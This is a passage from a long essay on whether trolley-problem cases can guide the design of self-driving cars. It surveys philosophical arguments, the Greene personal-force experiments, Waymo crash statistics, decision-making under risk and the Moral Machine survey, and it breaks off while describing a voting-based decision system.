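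A principle that fits the verdicts still has to pass the fourth step. Kamm agrees that it must also express a plausible value or view of how people stand to one another. One objection is that her own principle relies on odd distinctions. Suppose bombing an arms factory will kill civilians who live nearby. The principle seems to forbid the bombing if flying pieces of the bomb will kill them, but to permit it if flying pieces of the factory will. It is hard to see why this difference should matter to anyone.

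### The additive fallacy

Suppose a design team finds that people are readier to let a car hit a pedestrian who crossed against a red light than one who obeyed the signals. The red light may still make no difference if the pedestrian is three years old, so adding it to a list of factors with a fixed weight might not work.

Rachels inferred from one pair of cases that killing is never in itself worse than letting die. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this inference assumes that a factor which matters at all will make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked this assumption. He traced it to the idea that an act's moral status is a sum to which each factor contributes separately, and he asked why the factors should add up. If they multiplied, for example, a factor could make a large difference in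 one case and none in another. He also pointed out that somebody could describe an equally well-matched pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die. If Rachels's inference were valid, the same reasoning applied to that pair would contradict his conclusion.

Hill describes a disagreement of this kind in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*. Rachels's cases suggest that killing is no worse than letting die, while Hill's own cases suggest that it is. Hill thinks at least one of these intuitions is mistaken, and each side has an explanation of how the other went wrong. But if Kagan is right, both intuitions could be correct about their own cases, and the mistake would be generalising from either one.

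The same factor can make one case better and another worse. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) uses the example of a view associated with Kant, on which it is better if a virtuous person is happy but worse if a vicious person is. This view would be contradictory if happiness added the same amount of value in every case.

Brown thinks the fault lies in a careless definition of adding. If the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values, then adding a fact to itself makes its value equal to twice itself, so every fact must have a value of zero. The mistake is to count shared parts twice. Brown's corrected rule counts them once and is compatible with the Kantian view. This defends the idea that values add up, but it doesn't save Rachels's argument, because happiness can still add value when a person is virtuous and reduce it when a person is vicious.

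Some patterns of judgment defeat fixed weights altogether, as Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, shows with an example from John Horty. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose you ought to run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but not if it is only one of them. Score each factor +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, with weights *w*₁ for heat and *w*₂ for rain, and run if the weighted total is at least zero. Then:

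- Heat without rain should rule out running, so *w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0.
- Rain without heat should rule it out too, so *w*₂ − *w*₁ < 0.

Adding the two lines gives 0 < 0, so no weights will work. A defender of adding can reply that heat and rain matter only because they cause discomfort, so the sum should include discomfort instead. Keeling allows this reply to the example. His main argument is that the model cannot handle both decisions in which either of two factors is enough and decisions in which both are needed.

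Some factors may also have no weight in the ordinary sense. Kamm notes that a constraint on harming people is supposed to take priority over the greater good, not just be one consideration weighed against it. A team that recorded the constraint as "minus two lives" would misrepresent this view.

One good counterexample refutes the claim that only harm counts, however factors combine. But the way they combine limits what a team can conclude about other crashes from the motorcyclist case. If the verdicts on two paired cases differ, the factor that varies between them matters in at least some cases, but if the verdicts are the same, it may still matter in others.

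### The trapdoor

Psychologists have found that people's judgments combine factors unevenly. The familiar comparison between throwing a switch and pushing a man off a footbridge is a poor test of any single factor because the cases differ in more than one way. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) points out that only the push involves physical contact and makes the victim's death a means.

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, separated some of these differences. They wrote four versions of the footbridge case and gave each to a separate group of between 72 and 160 people, who rated the act on a nine-point scale of acceptability. A man called Joe could:

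- push a workman off the bridge with his hands;
- push him off with a pole;
- drop him through a trapdoor, using a switch right beside him;
- drop him through the trapdoor with a switch some distance away.

In every version, the workman's body stops the trolley and saves five people. Neither distance nor touching made a significant difference to people's ratings. The ratings depended on what the researchers call personal force, which is present when the agent's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim. People rated using the trapdoor with the nearby switch as more acceptable than using the pole, by a moderate 0.40 of a standard deviation (p = .006). The trapdoor versions still averaged only about 5, the middle of the scale.

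The researchers repeated the test with 91 people, using a scenario in which an overloaded speedboat can reach five drowning swimmers only if it loses a passenger who cannot swim. On a seven-point scale where 1 meant forbidden and 4 meant permissible, participants gave pushing the passenger out by hand an average rating of 2.28 and pushing with an oar 2.33. They gave accelerating so that the passenger tumbled off the back an average of 3.3.

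Another experiment, with 366 people, varied personal force and intention together. In one version, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and knocks a man off on the way. In another, he has to push the man aside to get past. The other two versions involved no personal force, and the victim's death was a means in one and a side effect in the other. Only the deliberate push lowered the ratings, and the other three versions did not differ significantly. Testing personal force only in accidental collisions would therefore have suggested that it doesn't matter.

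Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, applies the fourth step to this finding. If a friend called from the trolley tracks for moral advice, you would not say that it depends on whether he has to push the man or can use a switch. Personal force comes from the agent's muscles, so it is an even stranger factor to apply to a car. The nearest equivalent may be a contrast in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020), where a swerving car either hits an old lady directly or hits a scaffold that collapses and kills her. Few people would defend a planner that chose the scaffold only because it kills her indirectly.

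Greene admits that personal force and intention do not explain everything. They do not explain, for example, why people judge the trapdoor case differently from the loop case, since in both the victim's body stops the trolley and nobody pushes him. People also recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, which takes no pushing. Personal force may therefore be a proxy for another feature that researchers have not yet isolated, and that could prove less arbitrary.

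### Should designers distrust case intuitions?

In 2023, the philosopher Peter Königs used the trapdoor finding to argue that designers should give little weight to case intuitions about crashes. He treats the trolley problem as a paradox, which he sets out in six propositions:

1. In some cases, such as the bystander's, it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save several.
2. In others, such as the footbridge, it is impermissible.
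3. So the two groups of cases differ in what is permissible.
4. The two groups do not differ in any way that matters morally.
5. If cases do not differ in any way that matters morally, the same thing is permissible in both.
6. So the two groups do not differ in what is permissible.

The third proposition contradicts the sixth. Königs's "optimistic solution" rejects the fourth by finding a principle that explains the intuitions and is plausible in its own right. He thinks such a solution would be useful for cars. Designers could test any proposed rule against the trolley verdicts, and the principle itself would probably apply to crashes, alongside other considerations that would still prevent designers from copying a trolley verdict straight into a similar-looking crash.

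Königs doubts that anyone will find such a principle, since philosophers have searched for decades and critics soon find counterexamples to each proposal. A principle would also have to explain why, as he reports from Greene's work, most people object to pushing the man but accept dropping him through a trapdoor. Königs cannot see what morally relevant difference there could be. Nye (2014), in *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, reaches a similar result. He starts with a case where harming someone as a side effect seems permissible and makes eleven changes, each of which he considers as irrelevant as the victim's skin colour. He ends with a case where someone is harmed as a means, which seems impermissible.

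The pessimistic solution, which Königs prefers, is to stop trusting the intuitions behind the first two propositions. The third then loses its support and the paradox disappears. We can do this without knowing what triggers those intuitions, as long as we are fairly confident that it isn't morally relevant. Since crashes are so much like trolley cases, Königs thinks intuitions about crashes deserve no more trust.

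Königs suggests that designers start from more general judgments. It is better to kill fewer people than more, and killing is worse than injuring. It seems more acceptable to hit someone who broke the traffic rules than someone who obeyed them, or another road user than a person sitting at a pavement café. People in cars should not shift their risks onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen ways to travel that are less dangerous to others. Königs doesn't claim that these judgments settle what a car should do, and he accepts that ethicists dispute others, including the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm.

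Königs disputes the objection that trolley intuitions go wrong only because the cases are so simple and that people would judge realistic crashes better, arguing that nobody has shown simplicity to be the cause. Researchers who ask about crashes will probably simplify them too. Realistic crashes would also add the kind of details people handle badly, such as risk and the reactions of other drivers.

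Königs also considers whether general judgments merely summarize intuitions about cases. If we believe that hair colour is irrelevant only because we have judged many cases in which it made no difference, then bad intuitions have shaped the general judgment too. He answers that sacrificial dilemmas can be only a small fraction of the cases behind such judgments, so reliable intuitions about the other cases would far outweigh the bad ones. He adds that if our general judgments about trolley cases summarized our trolley intuitions, the two would not conflict, as they plainly do.

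The argument gives good reason for caution, but the evidence does not support distrusting every crash intuition equally. The trapdoor result casts doubt on one contrast, and does not show which of its two verdicts to give up. The intuitions are also less erratic than Königs suggests. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) describes a study in which people in each of 42 countries ranked the switch, loop and footbridge cases in the same order, although they differed in how acceptable they found the sacrifice. People everywhere could still be responding consistently to something irrelevant.

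Giving up the intuitions also makes it harder to reject the claim that only harm matters. The verdict on the skidding motorcyclist is an intuition about a particular crash, so on Königs's view it is weak evidence against that claim. Keeling could appeal to the general judgment that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but ethicists disagree about that judgment.

### From a principle to a fleet of cars

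Even a trustworthy verdict about a trolley case does not tell engineers how to build a car. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends argue that trolley cases should be used to test general principles, and that designers are wrong to program a car to copy the verdict in a crash that looks similar.

Their reason has to do with how the cars learn. Programmers train them on examples and have to decide how many of those should be crashes. Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who disagree. One wants to leave out unavoidable crashes because they are rare and training on them could make the car worse at ordinary driving or lead it into more crashes. The other thinks it is extremely important for the car to do the right thing in such crashes, however rare they are.

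Suppose both programmers accept, partly because of a trolley case, that they should save as many lives as possible. This principle may favour the first programmer, as some invented figures show. Without crash examples, the cars have 100 unavoidable crashes a year and kill an average of two people in each, or 200 in total. With crash examples, they kill an average of only 1.2 people per crash but have 180 crashes, so 216 people die. On these figures, the principle favours the first design, even though one of its cars may someday steer into five people instead of one.

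Basl and Behrends don't claim that crash training actually makes a car worse at ordinary driving, and engineers would have to measure whether it does. If they could train a car for crashes without harming its ordinary driving, the same principle would support doing so. Either way, a team that compared the two designs only on trolley cases would miss most of the deaths that the choice affects.

### Checking a set of cases

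Before a team draws conclusions from its cases, it can check them for the faults that have misled researchers.

- List every difference between the two cases in a pair, including what else each agent could have done. Hill's objection to the bathtub cases came from an option that only Jones had.
- Match the wording. Two earlier studies found that people judged the loop case differently from a version in which a weight behind the man stops the trolley. Greene and colleagues found no difference, and blame the earlier result on a description of the victim in the loop case as a "heavy object". Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 published dilemmas to control for length, style and the form of the question, as well as for four moral factors.
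- Test each factor with a second one both present and absent, as in the four versions of the motorcycle crash. Then repeat the test in a different setting, as Greene and colleagues did with the speedboat.
- Include a change that should make no difference, such as the colour of the pedestrian's coat. If the verdicts move, something is wrong with the cases or with the judgments.
- Ask what people think would really happen. Greene and colleagues found that people rated an act as less acceptable if they expected it to turn out worse than the story stipulated.
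- State the factor in a general sentence, without the story, and ask whether anyone would defend it as a reason. "The car may kill him if it uses a scaffold" fails this test.
- Record where each factor made a difference and where it made none, and leave its weight blank outside those cases.

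## Checking that the cases apply to real decisions

Even a well-matched set of cases may have little to do with the decisions a car makes. Critics argue that trolley-style crashes will hardly ever happen, that real choices involve risk, that the cases leave out too much, and that a society should settle these questions by compromise. An objection may rule out copying an answer from the cases into a car, yet only slightly weaken their use in helping a designer learn which factors matter.

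### Can a car both choose and crash?

The most careful argument that such crashes will hardly occur comes from Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*. A trolley case needs a collision that the car cannot avoid, and a car that can still choose whom to harm. Himmelreich doubts that these conditions go together:

- If all the car's systems fail, it can't avoid the crash, but it can't choose a victim either.
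- If the car is working and a pedestrian steps out while it is moving slowly, it has time to choose. But hitting a wall at that speed might only injure the passenger, while the pedestrian might die, so the harms are unequal.
- If the car is going fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it probably has too little control left to choose.

Himmelreich claims only that the two conditions might conflict, because whether they do depends partly on engineering. Rare crashes will happen over enough miles, so he rejects the simpler argument that they don't matter.

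Himmelreich's scenarios leave out danger from other vehicles. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, describe a heavy truck that suddenly leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. Because the truck brings much of the speed and weight to the collision, the passengers could die even if their car were going slowly enough to steer. So a car under control can face an unavoidable crash more often than Himmelreich's scenarios suggest. Davnall, however, argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* that an emergency stop is the best response to these dilemmas in practice, so the car never faces them.

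Keeling argues that even if cars will never encounter a trolley case, the cases can still be relevant. He compares them with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still predicts the behaviour of many real gases. Similarly, a trolley case may show how a factor affects what is permissible under ideal conditions, and the same factor may be present in a messier crash.

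The comparison shows that a case can be useful even if it never happens. Scientists can measure real gases to find out where the law becomes inaccurate, for example at very high pressure, but nobody can check a verdict on an imaginary crash by measuring whether an act in a real one was permissible. Keeling assumes that factors work in roughly the same way in real and imaginary crashes unless we have good reason to think otherwise. Basl and Behrends similarly think that critics can't dismiss the cases just for being unrealistic and have to name the differences that matter.

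The rarity of trolley-style cases is therefore mainly an objection to using them to find answers. A team gains little by programming its cars for a crash they will never have, but it can still learn from the case that harm is not the only factor in a decision.

### What robotaxi records show

David Twohig, who has worked for the American robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth, because in theory a self-driving car should never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident (Caradisiac, *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, August 2026). This is one expert's view, not a company statement. Waymo's own announcements are about avoiding crashes. In June, for example, it presented a virtual human driver called ReD that is meant to help its robotaxis do so (Dent, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, 2026).

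Waymo also publishes its crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 3, or 95 per cent fewer. They had about 180 crashes that injured anyone, whoever was at fault, compared with an expected total of just over 1,000 for human drivers. Seven of the 180 were pedestrian crashes, compared with an expected 93 or so. The method comes from peer-reviewed work such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

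These figures are good evidence that a car can avoid most of the injury crashes that human drivers have, and they show that it cannot yet avoid all of them, whatever should be true in theory. They don't show how often a car has had to choose between victims. Waymo sorts crashes into eleven types, such as front-to-rear collisions and collisions at intersections, and none of these types indicates which other paths the planner could have taken. If a car chose the less harmful of two bad paths, the data would show an ordinary crash, or no injury crash if nobody got hurt.

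Even if somebody examined every crash in the 271.3 million miles and found no choice between victims, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 90 million miles, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. If cars covered that distance each year and such choices arose once every 90 million miles, they would face around 35,000 of them a year.

The record also covers a limited range of driving. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. Faster roads could produce a different mix of crashes. For now, the data support spending most effort on avoiding crashes, but they don't show whether choices between victims are too rare to plan for.

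### Choosing under risk

Noah Goodall, who studies transport, objected in 2016 that trolley cases treat outcomes as certain. Nyholm and Smids use their truck case to show how much a self-driving car's planner would have to estimate. The planner doesn't have the weight of the truck's load, and it can't determine whether the driver will steer back or brake just before the impact. It can only estimate how slippery the road is. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may step out of the way. Himmelreich adds that the planner cannot even establish with certainty that a collision is unavoidable.

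Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Many people might object to swerving to save five people if it was certain to kill the pedestrian, but accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him. We can't learn from a trolley case whether they should accept a 10 per cent chance. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, whom Himmelreich quotes, wrote in 2012 that of the principles to come out of the trolley literature, "none can handle the problem of garden-variety risk".

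Keeling replies with the standard model of decisions under risk. It has four parts:

- a set of possible worlds, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, exactly one of which is the actual world;
- a set of acts, where *a*(*w*) is the outcome of doing act *a* in world *w*;
- a credence function, *cr*, which gives the car's degree of belief that each world is the actual one;
- a utility function, *u*, which gives the moral value of each outcome.

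The best-known rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = *cr*(*w*₁) × *u*(*a*(*w*₁)) + … + *cr*(*w*ₙ) × *u*(*a*(*w*ₙ))

Some invented figures for the truck case show how this works. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the truck keeps coming. If it does, all five passengers will die unless the car swerves. If the car swerves, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pedestrian fails to get clear and dies. If these two chances are independent, there are four worlds.

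| World | Credence | Deaths if the car stays | Deaths if it swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck keeps coming, pedestrian does not get clear | 0.18 | 5 | 1 |
| Truck keeps coming, pedestrian gets clear | 0.02 | 5 | 0 |
| Truck steers back, pedestrian does not get clear | 0.72 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck steers back, pedestrian gets clear | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Staying in lane leads to 1.0 expected deaths and swerving to 0.9, so a car programmed only to minimize expected deaths should swerve. But Keeling defines an outcome broadly enough to include how somebody dies. If the car swerves, it may kill the pedestrian, whereas if it stays, the truck would kill the passengers. With the same probabilities, a utility function that treats killing as twice as bad as letting die gives swerving a score of −1.8 and staying a score of −1.0, so the car should stay.

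Keeling argues that trolley cases bear only on the car's utility function. They help us decide whether that function should distinguish killing from letting die, and he thinks the answer is the same whether or not the outcome is certain. There is no point in calculating expected utility until we have settled how to define utility.

This reply supports using the cases to structure deliberation, but concedes that they can't give verdicts on real decisions. Even if a car may not swerve when doing so is certain to kill a pedestrian, it might still be allowed to swerve when his chance of dying is 1 per cent. The cases may also show that killing is worse than letting die without showing how much worse.

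Strict prohibitions are even harder to fit into the model. A car that may never take any risk of killing a pedestrian can't drive down a street. Suppose it may take risks of up to 1 per cent. Two manoeuvres that each carry a 0.6 per cent risk are each permissible, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2 per cent, which is over the limit. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of problem for absolute moral rules in 2006.

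### Factors that appear only with risk

Keeling says that the same factors matter with and without risk, but fairness may be an exception. Suppose a car is bound to hit one of two pedestrians, who are alike in every relevant way. It could be programmed always to hit the one on the left, or to choose at random. One person dies under either policy, so a utility function that depends only on who dies and how would give both policies the same value. Many people would still prefer the random choice, because it gives both pedestrians a chance of surviving. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection in 1967.

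Keeling could answer that dying after an equal chance of survival is a different outcome from dying without any chance, and his definition of an outcome allows this. But a case with certain outcomes could not have revealed that fairness is a factor, because nobody in it has a chance of anything else. John Taurek's coin toss reveals it only because the toss reintroduces chance.

The distribution of risk may matter in other ways too. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car should expose its passengers to a small risk to protect other people from an equal or greater total risk. Suppose the car must expose either its one passenger to a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying or each of 200 pedestrians to a 1 in 100,000 chance. The pedestrians' total risk is twice as large, but each of them faces only a hundredth of the passenger's risk. Nyholm and Smids also point to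 the question of why it can be wrong to impose a risk on someone even if no harm follows.

Survey answers may also change when the scenario includes risk. In an experiment with Krügel's "continuous trolley problem", participants did not simply want the car to avoid collisions, and they were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. Earlier research, in which the deaths were certain, found that most people would not want to use a car that followed the rules they thought best.

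Designers can study these factors by writing pairs of cases that differ only in how the risk is spread. But the objection does apply to an exercise for structuring deliberation in which every outcome is certain, because it could leave fairness off the list of factors.

### What the stories leave out

Nyholm and Smids also object that the person in a trolley case decides alone, within seconds and from a few facts. Engineers, manufacturers, lawyers and citizens decide how to program a car long before any crash, and they can consider anything they think relevant, including who has a duty to prevent a crash and who should answer for one, which trolley cases usually ignore. The philosopher Allen Wood complained that real transport authorities keep bystanders away from the switches, and that the law would hold anyone who meddled with the switches responsible for any resulting deaths.

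Keeling accepts that trolley cases leave out responsibility and the special duties a manufacturer may have to its passengers, but argues that this doesn't make the factors they include less relevant. If letting someone die matters morally, it still matters when other factors matter too. Adding further factors also can't make it true that only harm counts.

Keeling is right about that claim, but his other reply is open to Kagan's objection that a factor may matter in one setting and not in another. Suppose the car is in the truck's path because its software misjudged a lane change. Its maker can hardly say the car would merely allow the passengers' deaths. Earlier events can change whether an agent is doing harm or allowing it, and a case that begins two seconds before impact omits those events.

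Trolley cases also leave out options. Goodall objected that they offer two choices when a real car has more. Thomson's later work suggests that this could matter, since she came to reject turning the trolley onto the workman after imagining that the bystander could also turn it onto himself. A team that tests only pairs of options can miss such an effect.

Trolley cases also describe a single decision, whereas a manufacturer sets a policy for every car it sells. For example, on 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, explains that Waymo's cars treated the dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before going on. Asking seems sensible for one car, but so many cars asked at once that the staff couldn't keep up. Several cars stopped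 at the same intersections with their hazard lights blinking while human drivers went around them. There were no crashes or injuries, and the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark intersections, but someone considering only one car at one intersection would not have predicted the jam.

These omissions make a stored verdict unreliable, because the missing details could change it. They also affect the use of dilemmas to structure deliberation, but a designer can partly correct for them by varying who is at fault, adding options, and asking about a rule for the whole fleet as well as a single act.

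### A moral answer or a fair compromise?

Himmelreich also thinks that trolley cases are about the wrong question, namely what one person should do. People with very different moral views have to share the roads, so he regards the problem as one for political philosophy, the study of how people can live together despite their disagreements. He thinks society needs a compromise that most people can accept, and he doubts that any solution to a trolley case would be one.

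Keeling agrees that the rules for cars need broad acceptance, but he sees no reason why moral arguments couldn't win it. The case for laws against theft and murder is partly moral, and most people accept those laws. He also denies that public opinion can settle which rules cars should follow. In social choice theory, a procedure turns everyone's preferences into a collective ranking, so those preferences alone determine the result. But Keeling says that if the public chose immoral rules, there would still be a moral reason to reject them.

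The comparison with theft doesn't answer Himmelreich's worry very well, because nearly everyone agrees that theft is wrong, while the worry is about questions that still deeply divide people. A compromise also doesn't have to be a calculation from fixed preferences, since people can give reasons and change their minds while negotiating. But Keeling's main point still holds, because citizens need some way to judge whether a proposed compromise is fair.

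Himmelreich's objection is strong against programming every car with one philosopher's verdict. It is much weaker against using the dilemmas to structure deliberation, which can help the negotiators find out what they disagree about. For example, two groups might both oppose swerving onto the pavement, one because the car would kill a bystander and the other because people would no longer feel safe on pavements. If the bystander were replaced with an empty bench, only the second group would still object.

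### The speed at a crossing

Himmelreich would rather study everyday driving, and writes in a popular article that extreme situations "are a distraction" from the hard questions, such as how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing with poor visibility.

Suppose a parked van hides one side of a crossing, and a pedestrian may step out when the car is 12 metres away. The car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 kilometres an hour, it stops within about 7.5 metres. At 50, it needs about 18 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at roughly 33 kilometres an hour. A trolley case about this crash would begin when the pedestrian appears and be about whether the car should swerve, even though driving at the lower speed would have prevented the crash.

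Driving slowly has drawbacks too. Covering the last 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h adds about 2.4 seconds to the journey. If a fleet passes such crossings a million times a day, the delays add up to more than 650 hours of people's time. Heavy braking and acceleration also affect noise, emissions and wear.

Himmelreich gives two reasons why such choices are harder for a car's designers than for a human driver. First, a person can simply "slow down", but engineers have to specify by how much, given the visibility, the traffic behind and the likelihood of a pedestrian. They could train the car to copy human drivers, but research has found that drivers yield differently to pedestrians of different ages and races. Second, a small difference in behaviour adds up to many injuries or delays when thousands of cars share it.

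The same method of paired cases works here. A designer can move the van, put a school next to the crossing or add a cyclist close behind, and ask whether the right speed changes. One of Himmelreich's examples can easily be turned into such a pair. In the United States, damages for a death depend partly on the income the victim's dependants have lost, so a company that wants to limit its liability has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones. A designer could check for this by comparing two crossings that differ only in the neighbourhood's average income, which few people would defend as a reason to choose a different speed.

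Speeds also leave more room for compromise. People who want 30 and people who want 50 can settle on 40, but a car cannot go halfway between hitting one pedestrian and hitting another. Everyday cases do not entirely replace trolley cases, though. The designer still has to decide whether a risk to a pedestrian counts for more than the same risk to a passenger, and a stark case may make that question easier to see.

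### Planning with incomplete information

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects that trolley cases misrepresent how a car makes decisions. Roff expects automated vehicles to use something like a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of choices without being able to see everything that matters. At the crossing, it might work like this:

1. The car assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. It might start with a 5 per cent chance that a pedestrian is behind the van.
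2. It takes an action, such as slowing down.
3. It makes an observation and updates the probabilities. Suppose its sensors detect movement, which they do 80 per cent of the time when someone is there and 10 per cent of the time when nobody is. The chance that there is a pedestrian rises to about 30 per cent.
4. It chooses again, following a policy that links each set of probabilities to an action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less.

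Engineers decide what earns a reward, and the car can learn a policy by trial and error. Roff points out that this takes a lot of practice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate. To teach a car how to handle trolley cases, engineers would have to run many versions of them and specify in advance what counts as right, so Roff argues that the math cannot help unless they already know the right answer.

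So a designer who wants verdicts again faces LaCroix's question of where a trustworthy answer would come from. The argument depends little on the particular model, since any planner that learns from rewards needs someone to define those rewards.

Roff would also exclude trolley cases from the choice of rewards, and have designers consider values such as privacy, fairness and access to transport. This goes too far, because if the rewards cover deaths, they have to treat killing and letting die either alike or differently, and comparing cases is one way to decide which is more defensible. Roff suggests that a car that respects rights has no trolley problem, because it must not kill anyone, however many people that would save. But a car whose brakes have failed might kill someone on every available path, like Foot's tram driver.

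Roff's model shows the value of finding out more, which a single choice leaves out. Slowing down near the van protects a pedestrian who may be there and gives the car more time to detect one. To include this factor, a designer has to describe a sequence of choices, including what information the car had at 50 metres, what it did next and what further information it had by 20 metres.

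## Using answers collected from the public

Philosophers disagree about what a self-driving car should do in a crash, so a company that sells cars to the public may prefer to ask the public. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports on the largest attempt to do so.

### A website with 40 million answers

The team opened the Moral Machine website to the public in June 2016. Each visitor saw a car whose brakes had suddenly failed, with one picture showing the outcome if it stayed on course and another showing the outcome if it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of characters and spared another. The visitor clicked on the preferable outcome, and after 13 scenarios received a summary to share with friends. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

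The scenarios varied nine factors. Six were about the characters: their species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them.

The respondents selected themselves. Of those who gave their details, 27 per cent were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the team reweighted the American answers to match the US population on gender, age, income and education, nearly all the effects kept their direction and order. But reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out such a website and people who don't.

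### Estimating the effect of one factor

A visitor who spares a girl instead of an old man may be responding to age, gender or the traffic signal. To separate these, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a survey method in which several features of the options vary at once. For age, it works like this:

1. Treat each side of a scenario as a separate record, and note whether the respondent spared the characters on that side.
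2. Work out how often respondents spared young characters, and how often they spared old ones.
3. Subtract the second share from the first.

Suppose 1,000 scenarios set young characters against old ones, and respondents spare the young in 745 of them. The effect is the difference between the two shares, 0.745 and 0.255, which is 0.49, the figure the team found. This subtraction isolates the effect of age because the software assigned the other features at random, so the young were as likely as the old to be in the car or to be crossing on red. Some comparisons needed a correction. For example, passengers can't jaywalk, so the team compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenarios without signals.

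Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) list all nine effects in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*. The last column below converts each effect into an approximate share of choices. This works because the scenarios used to estimate each effect always set the two sides of the factor against each other.

| Respondents tended to favour | Effect | Share choosing this side |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
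| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| The young over the old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal crossers over jaywalkers | 0.35 | 68% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 68% |
| The fit over the less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

Very different populations can produce the same effect. An age effect of about 0.5 could mean that every respondent spares the young three times out of four, or that half always spare the young while the other half ignore age.

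The effects also depend on which scenarios the researchers include. Awad and colleagues expected that if they added scenarios with similar characters on both sides, and gave them equal representation, the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status would halve, while the effect of number would stay the same. So the similar effects of number and age in the table don't show that people care equally about sparing an extra person and sparing a younger one.

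A designer who wants verdicts can treat the data as 40 million votes on what cars should do, but will usually need a model that predicts answers from the factors in a scenario. There were about 26 million possible scenarios, so each received fewer than two decisions on average, which is usually too few to show what the majority would choose in a particular crash. Someone who wants to structure deliberation can use the effects more directly, as evidence of which factors influence people's answers, and then ask which factors should influence them.

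Awad and colleagues mostly favour using the public's answers to structure deliberation. They call the three strongest preferences "building blocks for discussions" of machine ethics, even if policymakers end up rejecting them. But they also look forward to a community deciding what is right and making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences", which is closer to using the dilemmas to find answers.

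### Differences between countries

The team compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also strongly favoured women and fit people, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Respondents' personal traits mattered less, and none of the six the team examined, such as income or religiosity, reversed any of the preferences.

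Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and those in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. A designer who copies these verdicts has to decide whether a car should change its behaviour at a border. If the designer is studying factors instead, the link with inequality is a reason to be suspicious of the preference for high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, the preference for executives over homeless people may reflect the society people live in more than any considered view about whom to save.

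### From individual preferences to a choice

Some of the same researchers soon used the data to choose for the car. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system that predicts how people would vote on a new crash. It has four steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The team used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, or about 14 each.
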